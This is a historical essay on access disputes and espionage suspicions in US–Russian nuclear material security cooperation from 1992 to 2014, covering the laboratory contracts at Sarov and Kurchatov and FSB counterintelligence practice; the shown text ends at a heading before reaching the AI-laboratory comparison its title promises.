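# Espionage suspicions and site access in US–Russian nuclear security cooperation, and what they predict for AI laboratories

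## What the programmes did and why they needed entry to secret sites

From 1992 to 2014 the United States paid for better security at nuclear sites in Russia. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials feared that bomb material would pass from badly guarded buildings to terrorists or to governments seeking weapons. They wanted their own engineers to enter the buildings before, during and after each job to check that the equipment was installed properly and that nobody misused the money. The Federal Security Service (FSB), which handles counterintelligence inside Russia, worried that the visitors would gather intelligence. *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Roth, 2015) describes site access as a major area of disagreement between the two governments. Russia stopped most of the cooperation at the end of 2014.

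### What Russia inherited

The US Energy Department counted 603 tonnes of weapons-usable material in Russia, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can go into a bomb without further enrichment or reprocessing. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), an audit that the General Accounting Office wrote for Congress, 25 kilograms of the uranium or 8 kilograms of the plutonium could be enough for one weapon, and the whole stock for almost 40,000. The material gives off little radiation, so a thief could handle it in fair safety, and one or two people could carry it away in portable containers. Russia had roughly as much again inside its warheads. The National Academies, in *Importance of Modern MPC&A Systems in Russia* (1999), put the total at about 1,350 tonnes, half of it in weapons. (MPC&A stands for material protection, control and accounting, the trade's name for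 this kind of security.)

Soviet officials had protected the material mainly by controlling people. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), an earlier audit under the same title, describes the system. The state put its weapons work in closed cities, behind fences and guards. The KGB screened staff and kept watching them, and as a rule nobody touched nuclear material unless two employees and a security officer were present. Anyone who broke the rules faced severe punishment. The borders were closed, and there was no black market where a thief could sell the material.

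The bookkeeping was much weaker. Plants kept paper accounts, mostly to show that they had met their production quotas, and used standard estimates instead of measuring the material that stuck in pipes and machinery. American laboratory officials suspected that some managers had kept a reserve off the books to cover months when production fell short. When GAO's auditors visited the Institute of Physics and Power Engineering at Obninsk, the staff were still counting the small uranium and plutonium fuel disks at one reactor. They had between 70,000 and 80,000 but could not give an exact figure.

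These arrangements worked while the workers were loyal, well paid and isolated. In the 1990s inflation and late wages reduced the value of their pay, and criminals grew more powerful. An official at one large weapons site told GAO that employees had gone months without wages, and that the closed city now admitted businesspeople and outside workers whose backgrounds the institutes knew nothing about. Thieves had already stolen platinum and gold there, but no nuclear material. Conditions worsened after the financial crash of 1998. The National Academies committee heard of guards leaving their posts to look for food, and the Energy Department spent about $600,000 that winter on emergency help for them.

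Nobody knows how much material thieves took. Russian officials reported about two dozen thefts and attempted thefts of nuclear-related items up to 1994, none involving nearly enough material for a bomb. In 1998, the FSB's office in the Chelyabinsk region reported a more alarming case, saying it had prevented the diversion of 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from the Mayak plutonium works (cited in Bukharin 2003, *The FSB and the U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Partnership*). American intelligence officials judged in their *Annual Report to Congress* that some smuggling had gone undetected, but they could not say how much. Better evidence was hardly possible where a plant's records could not show whether material was missing.

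### The money and the departments

Congress passed the *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991* a few months after a failed coup in Moscow. The act set aside $400 million of the Defense Department's budget for securing and destroying Soviet weapons, an effort usually called Nunn-Lugar after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Only about $10 million of this went to securing loose material, according to Talmadge's *Striking a Balance* (2005).

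Funding grew, and from 1992 to 2003 Congress authorised a total of $6.4 billion for threat reduction, which included scrapping missiles and submarines and providing peaceful research jobs for weapons scientists. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) found that the Defense and Energy Departments had committed $1.8 billion of that to security at Russian sites, about 98 percent of it for nuclear material and warheads.

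The Energy Department took over the lead on nuclear material in 1995 and set up the Material Protection, Control and Accounting programme (the material protection programme). Spending on this work rose from $1.7 million in 1993 to $149 million in 1998. The department first expected to finish installing equipment by 2002 for $400 million. By 2001 it expected to spend $2.2 billion and continue until 2020. The estimate grew partly because staff had found more buildings in worse condition than they had assumed, and partly because it now included years of help with running the equipment.

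Scientists from ten American national laboratories, including Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, did the technical work under contracts with the Russian sites. This arrangement began on a small scale in 1994. The scientists dealt with whichever Russian body owned the site. Minatom, the Ministry of Atomic Energy, ran the nuclear weapons complex, the ten closed cities where Russia made and dismantled its warheads and kept most of its weapons-usable material. It also ran many of the civilian sites. The armed forces held the finished warheads, which American estimates put at between 18,000 and 25,000.

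| Type of site | What it held | Russian owner | American department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons complex | Most of the weapons-usable material, in 127 buildings | Minatom | Energy |
| Civilian sites | Reactor fuel and research material, in 89 buildings | Minatom and independent institutes | Energy |
| Naval fuel sites | Highly enriched uranium for submarines and icebreakers, in 36 buildings | Mainly the Navy | Energy |
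| Navy warhead sites | Warheads in storage, in transit or with the fleet | Navy | Energy |
| Central warhead stores | Warheads in long-term storage | 12th Main Directorate of the Ministry of Defence | Defense |

The building counts come from the Energy Department in 2001 and cover only buildings it thought needed work. Two other Russian bodies had roles at many of these sites. Interior Ministry troops guarded nuclear facilities. The FSB owned none of the sites in the table, but it oversaw secrecy and kept offices in the closed cities.

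### How an upgrade worked

Work at a site began with a vulnerability assessment, in which American and Russian specialists estimated how likely the existing fences, locks and guards were to stop a theft. That likelihood depends on who the thief is. In its 1998 guidelines, the Energy Department told its teams to plan for an employee acting alone or a small group of criminals, and to give less weight to terrorists with explosives. This left the sites below American standards but let the department protect more material with the same budget. The teams gave priority to material that a bomb-maker could use most easily. They also tried to put barriers close to it, around vaults and workrooms, because a thief can get past a guarded perimeter.

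Workers then made rapid upgrades, bricking up windows, hanging stronger doors, fitting locks and putting tamper-evident seals on containers. The site marked off controlled areas and adopted a two-person rule, so that no employee handled material alone. Energy Department officials told GAO that these measures served mainly to detect and delay outsiders.

Comprehensive upgrades also addressed threats from insiders. They added electronic sensors, motion detectors and cameras, which guards could monitor from a central alarm station, and replaced paper ledgers with a computerised inventory. Buildings with less dangerous material got only the rapid upgrades.

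At Mayak, for example, workers laid interlocking one-ton concrete blocks over trenches that held more than 5,000 containers of plutonium. Each container carried a bar code and a seal, and the site added sensors, cameras and alarms so that guards could arrive before a thief got past the concrete. By February 2001 the programme had finished securing 81 of the 252 buildings and made rapid upgrades at 34 more. These 115 buildings held about a third of the 603 tonnes. The Energy Department had first planned to pay for spare parts, warranties and training for up to three years at each site, but by then it expected some sites to need help for longer. At six of the nine sites that GAO visited, Russian officials said they would find it hard to run the equipment without such help.

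### Four reasons for going inside

Energy Department officials gave GAO four reasons for wanting physical access, meaning permission for American staff to enter the buildings they were to secure. The staff had to confirm what material was there, design a system to suit it, check that workers had installed the equipment properly, and check that the site ran it properly and used it for the intended purpose. GAO's own findings suggest that these needs were practical, but each also required information that an intelligence service would want.

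At Tomsk-7, one of the closed cities, an American team installed its systems around material that posed little danger because it had not verified what it was protecting. To avoid that mistake, an engineer has to learn whether a vault holds plutonium or uranium, in what form and roughly how much. Those facts also help outsiders estimate how many warheads a country could build. Finer details reveal something about how the country's weapons work, and Russia kept some of them secret even in general terms. Bukharin gives the example of the isotopic composition of Russia's weapons-grade plutonium, which is the exact mix of plutonium atoms of different weights.

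To design a security system, the team has to know the layout of the rooms, the strength of the walls and how many people pass through the gates each day, since that traffic affects where a radiation detector should stand. Some Russian sites showed visitors only the outer perimeter, where they could learn none of this. The Russians had reason to be cautious, because a good vulnerability assessment lists ways to get in. A thief could use it, and so could a foreign intelligence service planning sabotage or looking for a place to hide a listening device.

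Checks on installation were meant to show whether new security equipment worked. At the Lytkarino Research Institute of Scientific Instruments, the new strengthened doors were ineffective, and American reviewers said the site should replace them. But these checks required return visits, and a person who sees the same hall twice may notice new machinery, missing staff or a fuller vault.

Perhaps the strongest reason for entering the sites was to see the equipment in use. At one site, GAO's auditors found an unguarded gate to a central store left open because employees did not want to bother with the combination locks. At another, the auditors set off the metal detectors on their way in and the guards did nothing. A third site had received heavy containers that bolt to the floor, but left some of them empty and kept material in the old ones. Auditors find such problems by watching guards work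 and comparing the inventory with what is on the shelves. Over time, they also learn the guards' habits, how fast the guards respond to an alarm, and how quickly material moves through the building.

An FSB officer therefore could not tell an engineer from a spy by their questions. *Cold War Atomic Intel* describes restricted access to nuclear sites and their staff as a main element of the Soviet defence against foreign intelligence. The Americans were now asking Russia to relax these restrictions for the country they had been meant to keep out, which gave the officer another reason for doubt.

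### Who decided what was secret

Minatom's officials also had a legal ground for refusing. As amended, the Russian Federation's Law on State Secrets (1993) covers the production and storage of the nuclear material used in warheads, and the location and protection of restricted sites. President Yeltsin's more detailed list, in *Russian Presidential Edict No. 1203* (1995), includes the isotopic composition of armaments, the storage of fissile material, and the design, operation and security of facilities in the nuclear complex. Americans who came to confirm the material, design the security system or check its use were therefore asking about things on that list. On a plain reading, the list also covered alarm systems bought with American money once they were in operation.

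The edict also names the agencies in charge of each kind of secret. Those responsible for the storage of fissile material and the security of nuclear facilities include Minatom and the Ministry of Defence, but not the FSB. According to Bukharin, the Minister of Atomic Energy and the heads of other ministries decided what nuclear information to classify or release, and the FSB generally lacked the expertise to do so. He concludes that Americans who wanted to exchange sensitive technical data had to persuade Minatom and the Ministry of Defence first.

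The FSB still had power over visits. It licensed and inspected every site that handled secrets, and it could turn a foreign delegation away from a closed city. Before deciding whether to give a secret to another state, the government must by law hear from an interdepartmental commission, and the FSB's director was one of the commission's two deputy chairmen. The manager of a nuclear site was legally responsible for protecting its secrets. He might badly want American doors and cameras, but he needed his ministry's consent and the FSB's tolerance to get them, and he would have to answer for whatever the visitors learned.

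## The first laboratory contracts, 1992 to 1997

From early 1992, American officials negotiated with Minatom, the Russian nuclear ministry, over government-to-government work, in which ministries settle the terms before passing the work to technical staff. Meanwhile, the directors of the American weapons laboratories were getting to know their Russian counterparts. In 1994 the laboratories began lab-to-lab work on security, which they arranged directly with one another, with government permission but little formal diplomacy. By then the official talks had produced only one agreement for work at a Russian site, and it covered uranium that could not be used in a bomb. The American laboratories signed contracts at both Russian weapons design centres within six weeks of getting permission.

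### The official talks and Elektrostal

The talks opened in March 1992 with a meeting that 60 American representatives attended, Paul White of Los Alamos recalled in *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a *Los Alamos Science* round table of laboratory staff who took part in the early work. The Defense Department held the money, the Energy Department managed most of the work and the State Department cleared the travel. All three had to agree on a position before diplomats could present it. Talmadge quotes a senior American official who said this allowed one significant exchange every few months. The departments' negotiators then treated any change to an agreed position as a concession to the other side. In *Cooperation to Secure Nuclear Stockpiles* (2006), Bunn, who advised the White House on Russian nuclear material in the mid-1990s, also blames an arms control bureaucracy that had learned to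 drive hard bargains with Soviet officials and now had to help them.

The terms gave Russian officials little reason to hurry. Congress had told the programme to buy American goods where it could, so most of the money went to American firms. Congress had also required recipients to let American experts inspect how they used the aid. Ron Augustson, a Los Alamos specialist helping to plan a large store for material from dismantled warheads, found there was no money to pay Russian workers or buy Russian equipment. Bunn is not surprised that hawks in Moscow saw a plot to disarm and dominate their country.

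Russian officials also did not want to admit to foreigners that they had trouble controlling nuclear material, and they had not settled which of them was responsible for it. Bunn writes that their security managers had spent their careers keeping American spies out, and nobody yet knew what would happen to a manager who let Americans into a secret site. Joseph Pilat of Los Alamos warned his colleagues at the round table against blaming only Washington for the stalemate, because he thought the Russian bureaucracy was at least as responsible.

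In September 1993 the Defense Department and Minatom finally agreed on a model security system for part of a fuel plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow. It covered a production line for low-enriched uranium, which can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment. The same plant held thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which the agreement did not cover. American negotiators hoped that success on the first line would lead to work on the highly enriched uranium, but through late 1993 and 1994 the Russians repeatedly refused to include weapons-usable material. Minatom probably agreed to the low-enriched line because it could show that line to visitors without revealing much that was secret.

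### Visits and physics experiments

The laboratories had a head start on the diplomats because their scientists had already worked together. In 1988 American and Soviet weapons scientists measured the force of an underground nuclear explosion at each other's test sites, in what the two governments called the Joint Verification Experiment. They had to make the permitted measurement without learning anything else about the bomb, and afterwards they worked together on devices to keep classified information out of the measuring cables. Viktor Mikhailov, who ran an instrument institute in Moscow, led the Soviet scientists. In 1990 he arranged the first American visit to the weapons institute at Sarov, a closed city then called Arzamas-16 that did not appear on Soviet maps.

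Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, asked the Energy Department that year to let him go too. He explained why in a 2001 interview (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Siegfried Hecker's Interview*). American intelligence agencies had spent a great deal trying to find out what the Soviet laboratories did, and Hecker thought the 1988 conversations in Nevada had been worth millions from an intelligence standpoint. He argued that Americans would learn far more by visiting. Officials turned him down because they thought the idea too risky. A counterintelligence officer who suspected that the early visits had an intelligence purpose would therefore have been partly right, at least about how their chief American advocate first argued for them.

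In December 1991, days before the Soviet Union ended, Energy Secretary James Watkins asked his laboratory directors how to stop Soviet weapons scientists from selling their skills abroad. Hecker suggested asking the people who ran the Soviet laboratories, and Watkins told him to do so. Mikhailov later told Hecker that he had taken the matter straight to President Yeltsin and that Yeltsin had approved it. In February 1992 Vladimir Belugin, the director at Sarov, and Vladimir Nechai, the director of the second weapons institute, at Snezhinsk (then Chelyabinsk-70), visited Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. Two weeks later Hecker and Livermore's director, John Nuckolls, flew to Sarov.

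At Snezhinsk the two groups spent a day drafting a list of joint projects that ran from warhead safety to environmental clean-up. Hecker writes in *A visit to Russia's secret nuclear labs* that he heard National Security Council staff had declared that the document did not exist and thrown it away. Watkins approved only basic science, because officials were already handling nuclear security through their own talks. The Russians were not ready to discuss security either. When Hecker asked at Sarov where the institute did its plutonium work, his hosts said it was done elsewhere. He also asked how the institutes would check, within a couple of hours, that all their plutonium was still there, and nobody answered.

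So they started with physics. In October 1992 Los Alamos and Sarov signed contracts for two series of experiments with generators that use explosives to compress a magnetic field. Los Alamos agreed to pay $100,000 for a test at Sarov and another $100,000 for five Russian generators to use in New Mexico. It took the money from its own research budget and paid only when the Russians delivered. It also chose not to track in detail what Sarov did with the money, so it did not need to send auditors.

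Both sides were careful about secrets. When the Russians gave Steve Younger, who led the collaboration for Los Alamos, a list of possible topics, he crossed out large parts because they were sensitive or classified. Some people in Washington feared that laboratory staff would give away weapon designs. In August 1993 Younger's group saw the first generator in one of the most closely guarded areas at Sarov. The Russians were willing to show them the generator but made sure they saw little else. Technicians stood in a ring around the visitors and bumped into anyone who strayed even twenty feet from the machine. When one American climbed on a chair to see the top, a technician cheerfully lifted him higher.

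The two teams fired the generator in September 1993, and the next month eight Russians came to Los Alamos for the first joint experiments inside its fence. Yuli Khariton, the chief designer of the first Soviet bomb, called the work "extraordinary" after so many bad years, according to *Lab-to-Lab* (Lindemuth 2017), a memoir by one of the American physicists.

Sarov's managers preferred to work with only the Americans, their old rivals. They were very reluctant when Hecker urged them to apply to a science centre that the United States, the European Union and Japan were setting up. They said they did not mind sharing sensitive matters with the Americans but did not want to share them with a wider group. Perhaps they thought that people who already built warheads would learn less from an accidental disclosure. They also wanted money quickly, and the centre took another eighteen months to begin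 paying out. Belugin had told Younger's group in June 1992 that Americans "talk, talk, talk" and that without results this would be their last visit. In August 1993 he took Younger aside, with no security staff present, and said his institute's staff were not being paid regularly and it could not buy medical supplies for its children.

### The contracts of 1994

In January 1994 Hecker and Belugin signed an umbrella contract that fixed the legal terms for up to $2 million of joint science. Each new project needed only a short order, sometimes just two pages long. Engineers from both laboratories asked to add nuclear security to the joint work. They already knew one another from planning the warhead-material store, a government-to-government project that had stalled. At a seminar in St Petersburg in 1992, Mark Mullen of Los Alamos had sketched a computerised accounting system on a napkin for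 Sergei Zykov of Sarov. The engineers could move fast on the lab-to-lab work partly because they had been talking for almost two years under the official project.

They still needed permission from Washington. Charles Curtis, the new under secretary at the Energy Department, gave it in April, the day after members of Congress had questioned him about thefts of nuclear material and the lack of progress in the talks. Hecker asked for about $2 million, and Curtis said he would find it. Younger then telephoned Radi Il'kaev, a senior scientist at Sarov, and acknowledged that the subject touched on national sovereignty. Il'kaev had to ask Moscow for approval, which he received after one weekend.

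Six weeks later, in June 1994, Hecker signed six contracts at Sarov. He signed similar ones with Snezhinsk and with the Kurchatov Institute, a civilian research centre in Moscow that Minatom did not control. During the visit Belugin drove him out through the city's double fence to see a convent, and Hecker asked how Belugin knew that nobody was leaving with plutonium in a lunchbox. Belugin said it could not happen because the punishment would be severe. Hecker kept asking until Belugin conceded, "It's a problem." Hecker had first raised the subject with him more than two years earlier.

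Construction at Sarov began within two months. It first produced a working model of modern accounting and alarm equipment that other Russian sites could copy, which did not by itself secure Sarov's plutonium. The work at Kurchatov protected actual nuclear material in Building 116, which held enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. The fence around the building was so overgrown that it is hardly visible in a photograph from 1994. By the end of that year, the scientists had largely finished a new security system for the building. According to Talmadge, the laboratories had spent less than $2 million on all this work.

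Both projects won over officials. Senior White House and Energy Department officials toured Building 116 in December 1994, and specialists from Minatom's own sites visited in February. Sarov showed its model to Mikhailov that spring. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Materials* records that he had the whole demonstration moved to Minatom's headquarters in May 1995 so that officials and managers from across the complex could inspect it. Rose Gottemoeller, then on the National Security Council staff, remembered that the Americans had given up approaching Minatom when suddenly "Minatom was knocking on our door."

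### How the laboratories handled suspicion

In *Doomed to Cooperate*, an interview by Phippen (2020), Hecker says the Russian government worried in the early years about Americans "learning too much". In 1994 Energy Department officials went to the headquarters of the FSK, as the FSB was then called, to say that the programme was not espionage. But people running a real intelligence operation would have said the same. The way the laboratories organised the work probably did more to calm the security service.

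The Russian scientists brought FSB representatives into the informal talks before the plans were settled. Talmadge's interviews suggest that this made the FSB much less likely to veto a project later. An officer who had helped decide how to secure a building could object to one room or device without having to stop the whole project.

Using Russian equipment helped too. Half of the equipment demonstrated at Sarov was Russian-made, and the two sides wrote the plan together in both languages. By 1996, according to Augustson, the Russians were preparing to make their own equipment for the most sensitive places. Russian production gave the institutes paid work and local spare parts, and presumably reduced the worry that a foreign alarm might contain a listening device.

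Hecker described how the scientists won political approval as "you work your government, we'll work our government." The American and Russian scientists agreed on a detailed plan, and each group then took it to its own government. A Minatom official therefore heard the proposal from a Russian weapons scientist who wanted it, and did not have to concede anything to an American diplomat. Officials on both sides found it hard to reject a finished plan that their own experts supported.

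The method depended on keeping a plan quiet until it was ready, which the two governments failed to do in 1995. They had decided to write a report on nuclear security for Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin. The laboratories were then discussing work at the four plants where Russia assembled and dismantled its warheads. The State and Defense Departments insisted on including these tentative plans in the report before the Russian scientists had persuaded their government. Russian officials struck out the part about the four plants, and the governments never finished the report. The laboratories did not make up the lost progress until the winter of 1997–98.

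Mikhailov, who became minister in March 1992, gave the Russian scientists political protection. He told Don Eilers of Los Alamos during the 1988 experiment that he had once sat on a committee that chose targets in American cities, and he later published a book called *I Am a Hawk*. Hecker compared him to a Republican president making peace with a communist government, since nobody could accuse him of being soft. Mikhailov could often persuade the security services that the work was in Russia's interest. He wanted the work because he felt responsible for about a million people in the nuclear industry whom the state could no longer pay on time.

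This protection had limits even while Mikhailov was in office. In late 1995 and 1996 the FSB began to impose more formal controls on what individual sites could negotiate for themselves. Mikhailov had been free to decide this in 1992 and 1993 because the Russian state was weak, which must explain some of the laboratories' early speed. But American diplomats faced the same weak state and gained access only to Elektrostal.

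### Which sites each route reached

By the end of 1996 the lab-to-lab programme was working at nine sites. The government-to-government programme had also improved after the Energy Department took it over and brought laboratory experts to Washington to help run it. By 1997 it had started work at 17 sites. Talmadge rates each site by how secret its activities were and how much dangerous material it held.

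| Sensitivity of the site's activities | Lab-to-lab sites | Government-to-government sites |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 1 |
| Moderate | 5 | 1 |
| Low | 1 | 15 |

The three highly sensitive lab-to-lab sites were Sarov, Snezhinsk and the plutonium works at Krasnoyarsk-26. Mayak was the only site on the government list that ranked as high. The Russians there would not let Americans into any area whose equivalent at the American plutonium works at Hanford was closed to Russian visitors. Most of the other government sites were civilian, such as reactor institutes and universities. Talmadge rates nine of the 17 government sites as low in significance by amount of material, but none of the nine laboratory sites.

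These figures overstate what the choice of route achieved. The Energy Department had directed the government programme mainly to civilian sites and the laboratories mainly to Minatom's defence sites, so the lists would have differed even if both methods had worked equally well. The ratings are also rough. Talmadge's text calls the huge Tomsk-7 complex quite sensitive, but the complex is rated only moderate. Starting work at a site did not give Americans access to all of it. Russian law kept them out of the most secret buildings at Sarov and Snezhinsk, so the laboratories worked out substitutes for entry, called assurances, such as photographs and signed certificates. The events of 1994 are stronger evidence for the laboratories' route. Diplomats and scientists both asked Minatom for access to weapons-usable material that year, and it refused the diplomats but reached an agreement with the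 scientists.

Managers at the Energy Department were less impressed. They told Talmadge that the early work had been chosen almost at random, with no overall ranking of sites or of the projects at each site. Scientists sometimes chose a task because it would build trust, even when another would have produced a working security system sooner. Some projects were only indirectly related to securing material, and some laboratories promoted their own products. By 1997 the budget had grown to almost $115 million a year, and the managers feared that one damning audit could end the programme. Leonard Spector, a former senior official, said, "You can't just rely on individuals once a program becomes this large."

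This complaint is partly right. Sarov and Kurchatov came first largely because Los Alamos staff had made friends there through physics conferences, the 1988 experiment and work with the International Atomic Energy Agency. But both places held large amounts of weapons-usable uranium, so they were important sites anyway. A ranked list would not have gained the Americans access at Elektrostal, where the negotiators already knew which uranium was more dangerous. The managers' case was stronger for later years, when many sites had opened and somebody had to divide a large budget among them. In 1997 the managers merged the two programmes and took over the negotiating.

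### What the participants' accounts leave out

Most of this history comes from people who were proud of the work. The speakers at the 1996 round table all worked for Los Alamos, and Hecker ended it by saying he hoped to hear the Russian version some day. Many Russians later wrote about the work. Roth (2016), in *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*, reviews a two-volume collection edited by Hecker with testimony from more than 100 American and Russian participants. Lev Ryabev, a former first deputy minister, explains there that nuclear dangers crossed borders and left the two countries "doomed to work on these things together". In a short statement published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Yuri Churikov of Snezhinsk says that the cooperation strengthened Russia's own security and that it needed normal relations between the two states.

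These accounts help explain why Russian scientists wanted the work, but the writers were not free to say everything. Hecker told Phippen that the articles had passed a classification review. In 2015 his Russian co-editors told him that political circumstances no longer allowed them to publish a joint book. Talmadge's interviews were also limited, because some important people refused to talk and others would speak only anonymously or avoided certain subjects.

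Memory is also unreliable on details. The round table's own chronology dates Curtis's approval to March 1994, while Hecker places it in April. Talmadge says Building 116 had an unarmed night watchman, while Bunn says the guard had a pistol. Such errors matter more when a witness reports what somebody else was thinking. Younger remembered Belugin pausing with his pen over the first security contracts in June 1994, and said you could see him thinking, "I'm taking a hell of a risk here." Talmadge repeats the story as evidence of personal trust, but the quoted words are an American's guess at what Belugin was thinking.

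The largest gap concerns espionage. In *Epilogue*, the collection's closing chapter, Hecker asserts that the work did not compromise either side's national security information. He could speak for what he saw and for his own laboratory's rules, but he could not know everything that American intelligence agencies learned from returning travellers, or what the FSB believed they had learned. He had himself recommended the visits as a source of intelligence in 1990. The scientists' accounts describe FSB officers only as people they had to persuade or bring into the planning.

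## Why the FSB saw American visitors as spies

In December 2001 a newspaper in Sarov, the closed city where Los Alamos had signed its first nuclear security contracts, published remarks by Nikolay Zelenkin, deputy head of the city's FSB office. He said foreign intelligence services had considerably increased their efforts against Sarov over the past several years. In the last three or four years, he said, the US Energy Department and its laboratories had hired many people who called themselves retired military officers and worked in security, administration or management. "Obviously, this is a cover," he said. "In reality, they are from special services." He thought their main task was to collect any information they could about Sarov's nuclear facilities. He said foreign services also wanted to know about the city's economic and social conditions and were trying to dismantle Russia's nuclear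 complex. That year the FSB had refused entry to about ten delegations, most from American laboratories.

Bukharin quotes these remarks at length. Zelenkin does not name any officers in them, and the only evidence he offers is the visitors' careers. American laboratories were expanding their own counterintelligence offices at the time, and some of the retired officers may have worked in those offices.

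Other parts of his complaint described things that Americans really did. The Energy Department ran a programme called the Nuclear Cities Initiative, which converted weapons plants to civilian use and looked for other work for their staff. James Toevs, who worked on it in Sarov for Los Alamos, describes it in a 2023 memoir on the website of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. He and Hecker asked people there to rate morale from 1 to 10, and the answer was minus 5. Congress wanted to judge the programme by how many secrets its new jobs had kept from countries such as Iran. Toevs thought nobody could measure that, because it would have meant finding out how many scientists had left weapons work. Any counterintelligence officer would want to know why a foreigner was asking such questions.

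The initiative also converted about 40 percent of the working area of Avangard, Sarov's warhead assembly plant. One of the initiative's stated aims was a smaller Russian nuclear complex, so Zelenkin needed no secret sources to conclude that Americans wanted this.

### How the service worked

The FSB took over the part of the KGB that had worked inside the Soviet Union. By Bukharin's figures, it had about 66,000 military officers and 18,000 civilians in 2003. Its Department of Counterintelligence worked against foreign intelligence services in Russia. A military branch had officers in warhead units and among the Interior Ministry troops who guarded nuclear plants. Another branch looked for ways secrets could leak from industry and helped institutes write rules for meeting foreigners. The FSB had more than 70 regional offices, and Bukharin thinks its offices in the ten closed nuclear cities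 were large. He warns that any account from open sources is somewhat speculative, and he relies mainly on a Russian book by Iosif Legan for the FSB's methods.

According to this account, analysts began by trying to identify the officers and agents of a particular foreign service and then forecasting what that service would target. In a report from the mid-1990s, the FSB concluded that foreign services were targeting the defence industry, and especially its nuclear facilities, "consistently and on a long-term basis". Officers used such forecasts to decide where to look, and their superiors later used them to judge the results.

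Officers then examined each visitor's career and itinerary and sometimes followed him secretly. They hoped to confirm that he worked for an intelligence service, learn his plans and personal weaknesses, and catch any attempt to recruit a Russian. If they suspected such an attempt, they investigated the Russian too.

Security staff could easily monitor visitors in a closed city. Toevs recalls that they met visitors off the overnight train, checked their names against a list and took their passports. The hotel locked their laptops in a safe. Visitors had to list the people they wanted to meet, and the head of security often crossed out some of the names. When Toevs met the director of another warhead plant at Sarov, the institute sent only "the usual security fellow", who took notes for the FSB in Moscow.

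After a delegation left, Zelenkin's office reviewed what its members had asked, what they had discussed and what had seemed to interest them. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *FSB counterintelligence and collaboration with Russian research institutions* describes a similar practice in recent years. Many Russian institutions tell the FSB the date, agenda and foreign participants of a meeting in advance, and the FSB recruits academics to report afterwards on the foreigners' views. Its officers also follow diplomats from countries they consider hostile, whether or not they believe the diplomats are spies. The Estonian service opposes the FSB and publishes such reports to expose it, but this one is consistent with what Toevs saw.

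Officers who decided that a visitor was a spy could steer him towards worthless information, feed him false information, waste his service's time or try to recruit him. They could also expose an agent who was too active. In a closed city they could refuse him entry, which was probably easiest because it required no proof. Refusal mainly hurt the institute that had invited him.

### The Edmond Pope case

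Edmond Pope, an American businessman, had nothing to do with the nuclear programmes, but his case shows how the FSB assembled its evidence. The FSB arrested him in Moscow in 2000 for allegedly trying to buy classified reports on the Squall, a high-speed torpedo. A court sentenced him to 20 years in prison, and President Putin then pardoned him.

In Bukharin's reconstruction of the investigation, the FSB had already decided that Western services were after the torpedo, and the Russian government had stopped Canada from buying several from Kyrgyzstan. Pope had once worked in US naval intelligence. After looking at which institutes he visited, officers concluded that he wanted the same technology, and they watched him almost continuously. They saw him step into the metro and straight out again on his way to meetings, which he held in places that were hard to watch. He bought the most disputed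 report informally and paid cash. He represented a small company, and the FSB knew of reports that US naval intelligence let its people pose as businessmen. He had also brought a technical expert, Daniel Kiely, who the FSB believed was there to judge the information and direct the search for more.

Most of these facts fit a businessman as well as a spy. A company that wanted to trade in naval technology might well hire a man with a naval career and send an expert with him. Pope's behaviour on the metro is harder to explain, but the evidence for it came from the FSB's surveillance team. Bukharin based his account partly on a video and a press statement from the FSB. He does not say whether Pope was guilty, and the pardon does not settle the question.

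The case against Pope looked strong partly because officers already suspected him when they interpreted his behavior. They had listed the torpedo as a target, so his career made him a suspect. They then took his use of cash and his odd route through the metro as signs of training. Bukharin mentions smaller habits that could mislead an officer in the same way. A man who keeps checking his inside pocket may seem to be working a hidden device, and one who often looks over his shoulder may seem to be checking for surveillance.

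By these standards, a delegation from Los Alamos looked more suspicious than Pope. Its members came from one nuclear weapons laboratory to visit another, which the FSB had already listed as an espionage target. Almost all of them were technical experts, and they had come to ask questions. Toevs had earlier done weapons research on nuclear-driven directed energy.

Bukharin thinks the forecasts made false alarms more likely. If analysts assume the worst and predict a rise in espionage at Sarov, a local officer who finds none may appear to have missed it, so he is under pressure to find spies even if there aren't any. A successful case could also make his career. Nikolai Patrushev, then the FSB's director, recalled that teachers at the KGB academy told students to consider themselves lucky if they ever took part in one. Presumably each new suspicion went into the next forecast, though Bukharin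 does not say so.

### Why the FSB became stricter

The FSB and its predecessors were too weak to be strict in the early 1990s. They had eight directors between 1991 and 1999. Many of the best officers retired or left for private business, and the service lost funding, informants and political influence. Bukharin describes its counterintelligence policy as relatively liberal until the mid-1990s and increasingly restrictive by the end of the decade.

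He attributes much of the change to institutional memory. The Soviet secret police helped create the nuclear industry. Their chief, Lavrenti Beria, ran the committee in charge of the first Soviet bomb, and his organisation built the Mayak plutonium works. In the 1950s the Kurchatov Institute classified all its work at the highest level, and state security officers checked everyone who entered. Soviet spies in the United States and Britain had also helped the bomb project, so the service knew from its own success how valuable access to a weapons laboratory could be.

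FSB officers also believed that Russia had become easier to spy on. Foreign services could now work from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet republics, or use companies and charities as cover. The FSB could no longer keep track of foreigners inside the country, and it worried that Russians who needed money might approach a foreign service themselves. American officials had a similar worry, but they feared sales to countries such as Iran, while the FSB feared sales to the Americans.

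Political changes made the FSB bolder. NATO's expansion and its bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 turned Russian opinion against the West. Some Russian observers thought the FSB also gained politically by pursuing spies, real or imaginary, among journalists, scientists and environmentalists. As the state recovered under Putin, fewer institutions could restrain the FSB. In late 2002 Russia ended its agreement with the Peace Corps, an American volunteer programme, partly because the FSB said some volunteers were gathering intelligence on conditions in the regions.

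The FSB imposed its first new controls on the sites in late 1995 and 1996, before the bombing and Putin's rise, so those events cannot explain how the stricter policy began. The number of visitors probably matters more for those years. Bunn, in his chapter of *End of an Era* (Bidgood and Potter 2021), writes that the FSB's concern grew as more Americans visited more facilities. As the programmes succeeded, they brought in more people for the FSB to investigate, just as it was recovering the means to do so.

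### The FSB's work against theft

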